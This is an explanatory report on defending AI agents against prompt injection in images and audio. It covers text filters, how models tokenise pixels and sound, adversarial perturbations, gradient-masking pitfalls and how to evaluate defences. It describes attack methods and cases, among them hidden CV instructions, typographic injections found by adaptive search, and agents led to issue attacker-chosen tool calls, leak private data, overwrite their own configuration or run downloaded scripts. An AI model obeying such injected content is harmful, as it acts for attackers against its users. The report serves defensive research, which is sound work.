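# Filtering what AI agents see and hear: why methods for text and code break down on images and audio

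## Background: filtering text and code, and what changes with images and sound

Input filtering means checking or cleaning material before an AI model processes it, so that hostile content cannot steer the model. It matters most for agents, systems in which a language model acts by clicking, typing or calling software tools. A vision-language agent takes both images and text as input, and it may see a web page only as a screenshot. Some agents also take in recordings.

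Prompt injection is content that an agent should read as data but that makes it act for an attacker. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows that line, it is treating data as an instruction, and the candidate never needed access to the recruiter's system. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, use nearly the same example and note that white text on a white background would hide the line from a human reader. An injection can do more harm when the agent can take more actions. In one incident they list, a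 web page manipulated Anthropic's computer-use agent into downloading and running malware.

### Why filtering works for code

The confusion of data with commands is older than AI. Telephone switches once took commands from tones in the same channel that carried callers' voices, so a caller could control a switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a new standard in the 1980s, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

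Databases have had the same problem. A website typically looks things up with a query in SQL, the standard database language, and a careless program pastes a visitor's input straight into that query. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) describes an online shop that retrieves a customer's stored card numbers by user name and card type. The programmer has protected the page by escaping, which here means doubling every quotation mark in the input so that the database treats it as an ordinary character rather than the end of a piece of text. The card type, however, is a number, and SQL puts no quotation marks around numbers. A visitor who enters a card type followed by an alternative condition that is always true gets every card number in the table. Escaping doesn't stop this attack because the input needs no quotation marks. Banning quotation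 marks would not have stopped it either, and would have blocked names like O'Brian.

The problem is solvable because SQL has a fixed grammar. A parser breaks any query into a tree, in which clauses branch into conditions and conditions into values. When the user's entry is harmless, some node of the tree has exactly that entry beneath it. The hostile card type has no such node, because part of it belongs to the comparison the programmer wrote and the rest forms a new branch. Su and Wassermann define an attack as a query that parses but in which some stretch of user input does not form a permitted unit. Their program marks the start and end of each input, then parses the query with a grammar that allows the marks only around permitted units. They proved that this check blocks every attack under this definition and no legitimate query. On real web applications, it made no errors and took about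 3 milliseconds per query.

Most programmers get a similar protection from prepared statements. The program first gives the database the query with placeholders in it, then supplies the visitor's values later, when the query's structure can no longer change. In an example from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide by the web-security foundation OWASP, a hostile string in the user field makes the database look for a customer with that exact string as a name. OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping instead. Placeholders cannot stand for table or column names, so OWASP advises having the program choose those from a short list of allowed names.

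### Filters for ordinary language

A language model has no placeholder. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the untrusted part, which helps somewhat, but the markers are also tokens in the same sequence.

Grammar doesn't identify the hostile sentence either. Injections are usually commands, but so are the items in an email headed "TODOs for the week", which Wang and colleagues cite from a standard test set as harmless material that an agent needs to keep. A list of forbidden phrases also fails, because an attacker can reword the request endlessly. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *PISanitizer* that a filter for prompts, unlike one for SQL, has to work out the intent behind a passage. Current text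 filters therefore use a language model to make that judgement, and they differ mainly in what they do with the answer.

The crudest kind of filter is a classifier that reads incoming text and rejects it if it resembles an injection. One such detector, DataSentinel, gives a model a code to repeat together with the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat the code as a sign that something in the text has taken control of the model. When a detector raises a false alarm, the agent loses the whole document. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that involve tools. Without attacks, a GPT-4o agent completed 81.4% of the tasks when unprotected and 36.6% when DataSentinel screened its input. Detection is even harder on long documents. In Geng and colleagues' tests on texts of thousands of tokens, DataSentinel flagged every clean document, and PromptGuard,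 a detector from Meta, missed between 50% and 99% of the contaminated ones, depending on the task.

PISanitizer, Geng and colleagues' own filter, locates the injected words and deletes them. It prompts a separate model to follow any instructions in the document and has it generate a single token. The filter then extracts the attention weights, which set how strongly each token of the document influenced that output. Tokens in an instruction that the model is following get high weights. The filter averages each token's weights within each layer of the model and uses the highest average as the token's score. It smooths the scores along the text, joins neighbouring peaks into groups, and deletes the strongest group if it passes a threshold. It runs this procedure up to five times in case there are several injections.

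On clean documents, PISanitizer removed 0.81 tokens on average. Under attack, 80% of what it deleted was injected text, and it found 90% of the injected text. On a question-answering task, it cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted) from 96% to 2%, even though the attack used an optimised string of tokens. Geng and colleagues argue that attackers face a dilemma, because the more compelling an instruction is, the more attention it draws. This argument assumes that whatever compels the target model also compels the model doing the cleaning. Their results with several target models, including GPT-5, support that assumption for the attacks they tried.

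DataFilter, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained by Wang and colleagues, reads the user's task and the untrusted data and outputs a cleaned copy of the data. They took about 19,000 ordinary examples, inserted an instruction from one into the data of another, and trained the model to reproduce the original data. Because the filter receives the task, it can remove injected instructions and leave a to-do list intact. A version trained without the task stopped every attack on AgentDojo but also removed harmless commands. When a tool returns JSON, a format of nested labels and values, the program filters each label and value separately and reassembles them, so a rewrite cannot break the format.

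On average across several benchmarks, DataFilter cut attack success from over 40% to about 2% and reduced the agent's usefulness by about 1%. However, an adaptive attack, one optimised against DataFilter, still succeeded 83% of the time. DataFilter also does much worse on long documents. In Geng and colleagues' comparison, a model's score at matching a summary to its source passage fell from 1.0 to 0.33 with DataFilter in place, even without an attack. Geng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result is plausible because DataFilter must copy out everything it keeps and Wang and colleagues trained it on generic instruction examples.

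So filters for text are also fallible, and none has a proof like the one Su and Wassermann gave for SQL. But they have two advantages. A program can remove one unit of text without changing the others, and a second model can read the hostile part because it consists of words.

### What a model receives from an image

An image file goes through several steps before it reaches a model as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Software first decodes the file, such as a JPEG or PNG, into a grid of pixels. Each pixel of an ordinary colour image holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue.

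The next step is resizing. Under the standard-tier rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, a 1920×1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456×819 pixels, and blank padding then extends each side to a multiple of 28. At one vector for each 28×28 square, that makes 1,560 vectors. Resizing can discard far more detail than this. In the example in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000×6000 image sent to GPT-5.6 goes from 35,344 squares to 2,500. Some models resize every picture to one fixed size, as *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) explains, and others work near the original resolution and use more vectors for larger pictures. Who does the resizing matters to anyone building a filter. Anthropic's interface shrinks most oversized images itself, but it rejects oversized screenshots from computer-use tools, so the application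 has to resize those and can run its filter on the same pixels that Claude will process.

The model cuts the resized picture into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, then turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which a small second network merges each 2×2 block of patch vectors into one vector of the width that the language model uses. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an 896×896 image yields 3,136 patches of 16×16 pixels in that model and, after merging, 784 vectors. Each vector summarises a square of 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Google's Gemma 3 compresses images more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides an image of the same size into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 vectors.

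The language model then processes these vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with those of the text. They are less like words than the name suggests. A text token gets its vector from a fixed table with one row for each vocabulary entry, while a visual token's vector is computed from thousands of pixel values and can differ from every vector in that table. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters that model at more than one point.

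### What a model receives from sound

A recording is a list of samples, measurements of the sound wave at regular intervals. The system in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) converts every recording to 16,000 samples a second. It then slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 128 pitch bands at each step. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and pitch along the other. An encoder turns the spectrogram into 25 vectors a second, and another module reduces those to one a second. Other models keep more. The one in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces 6.25 vectors a second, each covering about 160 milliseconds.

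Some models put a codec in between, which replaces the encoder's output with entries from fixed lists called codebooks. Mimi, the codec examined in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026), computes 12.5 vectors a second directly from the waveform and approximates them with codebook entries. Its residual codebooks are applied in sequence, each encoding the error left by the one before. The model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) starts from a spectrogram, represents each frame with 20 codebook entries at 25 frames a second, and converts the entries back into vectors for the language model. The audio tokenizer in *LongCat-Next* (2026) uses eight layers of codebooks.

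Inside such a model, then, sound is as discrete as text, but this helps a filter less than one might hope. The entries are not words, and the 500 entries for each second of sound contain no obvious phrase to remove. The attacker also edits the waveform rather than the entries, in steps as fine as the recording format allows, and only needs to change it enough to move a frame from one entry to another.

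### Two kinds of attack

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025), a paper from the security vendor Preamble, sorts image-based injection into hidden data, machine-readable text, and visual patterns that models interpret as commands. It also includes instructions carried in audio and video. The paper defines these categories but reports no measurements of them. For filtering, the useful distinction is whether an attack uses words.

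A typographic injection is a prompt injection written as legible words inside an image, such as a line in a screenshot or a sign in a photograph. The audio counterpart is an instruction spoken in a recording. A typographic injection relies on the model's ability to read, not on a defect in the vision encoder. Developers want their models to read because an agent that couldn't read the words in a screenshot would be of little use. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on about 30 million collected images of text and about as many synthetic ones in other languages.

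An adversarial perturbation is a computed change to pixels or sound samples that alters the model's output without using readable words. Researchers usually limit it with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Changes of that size across a photograph can be hard or impossible for a person to notice.

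Once a program has extracted the words from a typographic injection, the defender can filter them as text, though with all the weaknesses of text filters. Methods for text break down when the attack is a perturbation.

### What exactly differs

Images are discrete, like text, because pixel values are whole numbers, although people commonly call images continuous. But pixel values are so finely graded that a one-step change in one colour of one pixel is invisible, whereas the smallest possible edit to a sentence swaps a token, which a reader can see.

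Fine grading matters because it lets attackers follow gradients in small steps. A gradient gives, for every number in the input, the amount by which a slight increase would raise or lower the chance of a particular output. Resizing, encoding and the language model are all arithmetic, so an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient back to the pixels. The attacker then changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that makes the desired output more likely. Each change has almost no effect alone, but together they add up. Attackers use gradients on text too, and the optimised strings in Geng and colleagues' tests came from such a search. But a token can't be moved partway towards another, so the search has to swap whole tokens, and Geng and colleagues let it run for up to 500 rounds. Pixel values also have to be rounded to whole numbers, but this is a much smaller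 obstacle.

Deletion also fails against image perturbations. PISanitizer can cut an injected sentence out of a CV because the sentence and the CV's own text are in different places. A perturbation may alter every pixel of a photograph, so blanking out the altered values could erase the whole picture. A filter also can't tell from a pixel value of 123 whether the original was 123 or 120 with 3 added. It could still find and cover typographic injections, because their words occupy a distinct region of the image.

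Human review is also less effective for images and audio. A person can't see white text on a white page, but a filter can still read the whole sentence from the page's characters. A perturbation to an image or recording contains no sentence for a filter to read, and a reviewer who compares the picture with its description, or checks the recording's transcript, may find nothing wrong.

Images give an attacker far more possible changes to choose from than text does, though this may not be the deeper reason that text-filtering methods break down on them. An attacker who can add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has (10^5)^20, or 10^100, different strings to choose from. A small colour image of 224×224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If each value can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, it has 17 options (slightly fewer near pure black or white), which allows 17^150,528, or about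 10^185,000, different images.

The gap is enormous but explains rather little. Nobody could check 10^100 strings one by one either, and a text of about 37,000 freely chosen tokens has as many versions as the perturbed picture. Tightening the perturbation budget to a single level still leaves around 10^72,000 images. SQL allows an unlimited number of queries, yet Su and Wassermann's parser classifies every one correctly, because a program can compute the property that separates hostile queries from harmless ones. An injected sentence at least has a meaning that another model can judge, whereas a perturbation means nothing by itself and is hostile only in relation to the weights of the model that processes it. A designer who cannot identify the hostile part has reason to try methods that alter the whole image, including its harmless content, or that limit how much any small change can affect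 the model's output.

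## Setting the test: what the filter must stop and what it must leave intact

A filter that alters a whole image can remove both an attack and the small print the agent needed to read. Replacing every screenshot with a grey rectangle would stop all attacks on images, but it would also remove everything the agent needed to see. A tester therefore needs one figure for what a filter stops and another for what it damages. Both figures depend on choices the tester makes before the first experiment.

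### The attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends first writing down the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which security researchers call a threat model. Without one, nobody can refute the claim that a filter works, because its designer can always reply that a successful attack was one the filter was never meant to stop.

An attacker's capabilities depend first on which part of the input the attacker controls. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker control a pop-up on an ordinary web page and the page that its button opens. The attacker can reword the pop-up and change the background but cannot touch the user's task, the agent's prompt or the model, and the study excludes pixel perturbations. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026)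 instead lets the attacker perturb the pixels of the whole image, so a filter that does well in one test may be useless in the other.

A white-box attacker knows both the model and the defence, a grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence, and a black-box attacker can only send queries. Authors use these terms loosely. For example, Nguyen and colleagues call their main attacks white-box, but they are grey-box because the attacker has the model's weights and doesn't know about the defence.

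Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for every image meets these conditions, since the attacker may know the distribution but not the values drawn. An attacker can work out a fixed pattern by comparing actual outputs with expected ones, so it can't serve as the secret.

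Hiding the choice of filter may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made attack images using one publicly available filter and tried them on others without querying those filters beforehand. The images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. All the filters fed the same image classifier, which the attacker had, so an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

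### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Untargeted success can be misleading at a budget of 16/255, because the perturbation may damage the picture enough to confuse any model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore test untargeted attacks at 4/255 and targeted ones at 16/255. They also count only images that every compared system answered correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

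The right criterion depends on the agent's job. If an agent copies amounts from invoices, any wrong figure can do harm, so its filter must withstand untargeted attacks. If an agent can send email, the greater danger is a specific tool call chosen by the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues count a tool-call attack as successful only if the output contains the attacker's exact arguments.

An attack on a web agent can take several actions and stop partway. Zhang and colleagues record whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, whether it interacts with that page, and whether it completes the harmful action, such as entering a password or downloading a file. SnapGuard, one of the defences they tested, looks for injections in screenshots. With SnapGuard in place, an agent that works from screenshots alone reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the relevant runs but never interacted with it. Yet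 24.3% of attacks overall were completed, because some pop-ups started a download on the first click, without opening a second page that SnapGuard could flag. Counting only interactions with the attacker's page would have made SnapGuard look completely effective.

### What the filter costs

Robust accuracy is the agent's accuracy on attacked inputs. It can be lower than 100% minus the attack success rate, because an agent can ignore the attacker and still get the answer wrong. Clean cost is how much the filter lowers the agent's accuracy on harmless inputs.

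Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, against attackers who knew the model but not the defence. DiffPure rebuilds each image with a generative model. GTM blanks out the 5% of visual tokens with the most influence on the output. ASTRA shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with attacks. AVERT, the team's own method, looks for unusual directions in the activations and removes them only if the answer seems to depend on them.

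| Defence | Attack success | Clean performance kept, average of 13 benchmarks | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 100% | 24.5 |
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 68.5% | 81.3 |
| ASTRA | 81.4% | 100.5% | 31.4 |
| GTM | 1.8% | 90.4% | 94.1 |
| AVERT | 0.6% | 98.0% | 98.7 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean 2PU/(P + U), where P is the percentage of attacks stopped and U is the percentage of clean performance kept. It penalises a defence that does badly on either measure. It also gives the two equal weight, which few operators would accept if attacks were rare.

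The choice of clean benchmark matters just as much. With DiffPure, the model kept 97% of its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. Its score fell most on documents, charts and web pages, because rebuilding an image can erase fine text. A tester who used only MMBench would have missed these losses and approved DiffPure for an agent that reads screenshots.

Most filters can also run at different strengths, so comparing two of them at their default settings may only show that one designer was more cautious. AVERT's threshold depends on the share of clean answers it may flag. When Nguyen and colleagues set that share to 0.25%, AVERT stopped 78.6% of attacks. Above 5%, it stopped 99.8%, but clean performance kept falling as the share rose, reaching 82.5% of the original at 30%. A fair comparison adjusts the filters until they all lower clean accuracy by the same amount, say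 one point, and then compares attack success rates.

For detectors, the equivalent is to fix the false-alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, compares the share of attacks each detector catches when it flags 1% of harmless outputs. Even this comparison slightly overstates the detectors' performance, because the study sets the threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for scoring, whereas anyone deploying a detector has to choose the threshold in advance.

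The harmless examples should include some that resemble attacks. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages, and the share of attacks completed against an agent that also reads the page's code fell from 87.0% to 0%. They then tested the detector on the same kinds of pop-up, but with legitimate notices and no malicious link. It flagged 76.7% of them, up from 1.1% before retraining, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

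### Attacks made without knowledge of the filter

The simplest way to test a filter is to collect attacks that work on the unprotected model and count how many still work with the filter in place. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of injection through images, tests its defences this way but warns that the results leave out attackers who adapt to each defence. The collected attacks were not designed to evade the filter, so the result measures how much the filter disturbs existing attacks more than how well it resists new ones.

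In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published text defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output). The defences included special prompts, extra training, detectors, and hidden checks such as DataSentinel's, which asks a model to repeat a secret code. Most of the original papers had reported attack success close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using programs that generate a text, score the response and revise the best attempts. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

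Two prompting defences let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, but over 95% of adapted ones. For a model with extra training against injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, three of four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. PIGuard also cut the agent's task completion without attacks from 74% to 39%.

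The results also show a flaw in fixed test sets that is unrelated to the defence. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a filter that did nothing would have scored perfectly on that test. The adaptive search succeeded against the same model in 75% of cases.

People did even better than the search program. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them broke each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, while the program broke 69%. Pooling all the human attempts favours the humans, but the best single participant still broke 75%. Most individual attempts failed. Against MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls, only 0.4% of submissions worked on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low success rate per attempt can therefore be falsely reassuring when an attacker is free to keep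 trying.

All 12 defences were for text, but the same thing happens with images. With SnapGuard protecting Zhang and colleagues' code-reading agent, only 15.9% of attacks initially succeeded. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which plain borders in the test screenshots happened to trigger. A language model then used SnapGuard's reports to revise the pop-ups' wording and background for up to ten rounds, and the success rate rose to 80.6%. Across all 11 defences tested on that agent, the revised attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average, though most of the defences had barely reduced the success rate even against the unrevised pop-ups.

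AVERT's performance dropped less. When Nguyen and colleagues designed perturbations to survive its removal step, 23% to 26% succeeded, compared with 75% to 84% for the same images on the unprotected model. They also tried to make the perturbations avoid AVERT's detection test, but those attacks mostly failed, even on the unprotected model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that avoiding detection weakens an attack, but this particular attack may have been poor. The 23% to 26% success rate is therefore more informative, though a better attack might raise it.

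### How a filter can mislead the tester

Most attacks on pixels follow gradients, so a filter can defeat them by making the gradient useless while leaving the model just as vulnerable. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a filter rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a value from 117 to 118 doesn't change the output, because both round to 112. The gradient through the filter is zero, so an attack that follows gradients can't make progress. But raising the value from 117 to 121 changes the output from 112 to 128, so the filter turns a change of 4 into a change of 16.

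In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, each within the threat model its designers had chosen.

For steps such as rounding, they introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Calculating a gradient takes two passes, a forward one that computes the model's output and a backward one that traces how each input value affected it. BPDA uses the real filter on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the filter with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest replacement is no filter at all, which works because a useful filter returns something close to its input. If g is the filter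 and f the model, g(x) ≈ x, and so

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still makes progress.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack with a budget of about 8/255. BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. In the original paper, attack images made on a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the supposedly stronger white-box attack had, which was a warning sign.

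Filters with random steps need a different technique. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over several draws. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), and it rests on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation. A defence called stochastic activation pruning switched off parts of the network at random, and its designers had tested it with an attack that took only one step. Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten draws at each of many steps, and accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget of about 8/255.

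Gradients can also shrink to nothing or grow without limit when a filter runs a network many times in a row, as purification does when it rebuilds an image with a generative model. BPDA can avoid this by approximating the gradient, but a rough approximation may leave the attack too weak. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient by saving the intermediate images and recalculating everything else. They found that an earlier approximation had overstated one purifier's robust accuracy by about 25 points.

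Random filters also complicate scoring, because an attack program that stops at its first success may record a lucky draw as a real weakness. Du and colleagues therefore save the finished attack image and average the classifier's output over as many as 50 fresh runs of the purifier. The number of runs also affects clean accuracy, which for one purifier was 86% with a single run and 93% with 50. Testers should use the same number of runs as the deployed system will.

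### Checking the attack

When an attack fails, either the filter is good or the attack is bad. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues suggest checks that help tell these apart:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not converged, and the first result overstated the filter's strength. With a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
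- Increase the perturbation budget. Accuracy has to fall, and at half the brightness range it can't be better than guessing, because the attacker can turn any picture solid grey. If accuracy levels off before then, the attack is stuck.
- Try weaker attacks. Single-step attacks, black-box attacks and random noise should all do worse than a many-step white-box attack. If one of them does better, the gradient is probably masked.
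- Run the attack with the filter removed, and then with the filter's random draw fixed. It should succeed both times.
- Combine attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.

These checks can reveal a weak attack but can't prove that a filter is sound, and Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically. Search effort is a good first thing to check in published results. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search program up to 800 queries per scenario, while Zhang and colleagues stopped at ten rounds, so the best defences in the web-agent study may have done well only because the search was short.

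### Long tasks and rare attacks

Benchmarks usually score one answer at a time, but an agent may look at 20 screenshots to finish a task. Suppose a filter lowers accuracy by three percentage points at each step, the agent makes no other errors, and any error makes the task fail. The agent then completes 0.97^20, or about 54%, of its tasks. If the agent already made errors on 1% of steps without the filter, adding the filter lowers completion from 82% to 44%.

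This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them, but real agents can sometimes go back and try again. Errors may also cluster. If the filter erases small text that only 3% of tasks depend on, only those 3% fail. The true loss could be anywhere between these extremes, so the tester has to run whole tasks with the filter in place. False alarms also add up. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of screenshots would interrupt 18% of 20-step tasks if its errors were independent. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports the share of harmless tasks with at least one alarm.

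Rare attacks cause a different problem. Take a detector that catches 95% of malicious images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and suppose one image in 10,000 is malicious. Among a million images, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, which is 0.94%. The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

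precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct, π the share of inputs that are malicious, R the share of those that the detector catches, and F the false-alarm rate.

This effect is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, 89% of one detector's alarms are correct when one input in ten is an injection, but only 7% are correct when one in a thousand is. The most effective remedy is to reduce false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a worked example in which one interaction in a thousand is an attack and the defence stops 90% of attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% then raises the share of alarms that are correct from 8.3% to 47.4%.

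If one image in 10,000 is malicious, the 95% detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095% for half its alarms to be correct. Verifying a rate that low takes tens of thousands of harmless images. Zhang and colleagues saw no false alarms from any of their content detectors in 60 runs on ordinary pages, but even if those runs were independent, a true rate of nearly 5% could produce the same result.

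Whether low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. AVERT answers the question again with the suspicious directions removed, so a false alarm uses some extra computing time and perhaps makes the answer slightly worse. If each alarm stopped the task and called a person, someone would review about 106 images for every real attack. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests reserving such checks for high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases and the delay from a false alarm is acceptable.

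## Screening the words that appear in an image

A typographic injection needs no mathematics, only words in a picture, and those words give a filter something to find.

Attacks that use words in images are older than vision-language agents. *Dyslexify* (2025), which describes a defence, traces them to 2021 work by Goh and colleagues on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Words added to a photograph could make CLIP misidentify what it showed. *Dyslexify* attributes this weakness to CLIP's training, in which the model learns about pictures from the text that accompanies them. Attackers have since moved beyond false labels, and *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) lists attacks that use words in images to jailbreak models or to inject instructions into assistants and agents.

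An injection has to compete with the user's own request and make an agent do something the user never asked for, whereas a false label only has to change a description.

### One line at the top of a document

*Repeat-After-Me* measures how often an injection does this. Each of its scenarios has 100 tasks, and each task pairs an image of a document with a question about it. The attacker can add one line of text to the image but can't change the question, the tools or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

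In the main scenario, the model has a tool, such as one that pays bills, and an instruction to use it only if the user's request explicitly requires it. An attack succeeds only if the model issues a working call with the exact function name and arguments that the attacker chose. It doesn't count if the model only says it will use the tool or writes out the call as Python code. In another scenario, the system prompt contains a fictitious person's private details and forbids the model to reveal them. The attack succeeds if a chosen detail appears in the reply.

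Instead of describing what the attacker wants done, as earlier injections did, this one supplies the opening of the reply the attacker wants. The model can produce that opening and still answer the user's question. Averaged over six models, the change raised the tool-call success rate from 8.7% to 31.7%. A language model then reworded the injection for up to 50 rounds, with 32 versions per round, using the target's responses as feedback.

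After this search, the attack obtained the exact tool call in 47% of tasks on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On three open models, it succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. It obtained private details more often, succeeding 90% of the time on Claude and 99% on the other two commercial models.

The search mattered most on the strongest models. Without it, attacks that reused previously successful wordings worked only 6% of the time on both Claude and GPT-5.5, so a tester who stopped there would have thought both models fairly safe. Successful attacks on Claude took a median of 17 rounds, or more than 500 queries.

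Gradient-based attacks did far worse. Two of them, ARE and TransferEns, compute pixel changes on models whose weights are public and rely on those changes also working on other models. Neither succeeded on any model, even though the study put no limit on the size of the changes. A third, CoTTA, uses changes too subtle to notice. Among the commercial models, it triggered the tool call in 10% of tasks with Gemini and in none with the others.

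This is surprising because perturbations often carry over between image classifiers. *Repeat-After-Me* suggests that the number of possible outputs explains the difference. A classifier with K categories has K possible answers, while a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L possible replies of length L. With 100,000 tokens and a 30-token tool call, there are 10^150 possible replies, and the attacker needs exactly one of them. A written instruction avoids this problem because every model that can read it receives the same words. So if a commercial model's weights are secret, legible words are currently the more likely route to a harmful tool call. The argument is weaker if the attacker has the weights, or if any wrong answer would do harm.

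The attacker doesn't need to know the user's question or even which model the agent uses. Images tuned on Claude got GPT-5.5 to make the tool call in 20% of tasks and Gemini in 39%. When the researchers moved an injection to a different document with a different question, it worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

They also attacked a simulation of OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on its owner's computer, in which strangers could send it messages through a chat channel. OpenClaw's prompts warn the model not to obey such messages. They tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files, which it reloads at every launch. Text messages alone never achieved this with GPT-5.5 and did so 32% of the time with Gemini. Messages sent with an image succeeded 90% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 100% of the time with Gemini. One of these images, sent with a message to a real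 OpenClaw agent, led it to download and run a script. Screening only the text an agent receives therefore misses much of the danger.

### Warnings, blurring and transcripts

*Repeat-After-Me* tried seven simple defences on the tool-call images. The figures are attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning that text in images is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
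| Warning to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered transcript | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered transcript and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The warnings work well on Claude and Gemini but hardly at all on GPT-5.5. Halving the resolution stops most attacks on GPT-5.5 but leaves Gemini exposed. Tests with smaller lettering fit this pattern. When the letters were 8 pixels high, the injection succeeded only 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude, but 76% on Gemini.

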